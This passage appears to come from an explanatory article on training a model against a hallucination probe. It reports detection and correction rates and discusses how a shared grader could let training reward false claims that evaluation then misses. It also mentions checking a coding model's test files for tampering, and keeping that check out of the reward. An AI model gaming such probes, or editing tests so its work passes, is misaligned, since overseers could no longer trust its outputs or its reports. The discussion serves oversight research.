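High scores still didn't guarantee good corrections. The system detected 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. Even when it chose the best of 32 passages, 42% of the detected hallucinations were not properly fixed or withdrawn, according to Gemini's grading. Using a frozen copy of the model prevents the trained model's new activations from affecting the score, but the probe can still score the text incorrectly.

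Gemini also produced both the probe labels and the final grades. If Gemini consistently accepts a certain kind of false claim, the probes will learn to accept it, training will reward it and the evaluation will miss it. The researchers checked many of Gemini's judgements by hand, which reduces this risk. A company that trained its coding model on a probe for impossible tasks would have a more independent check, because it could compare the test files before and after each run. The company would have to keep that comparison out of the training reward, or the comparison would become a training target too.
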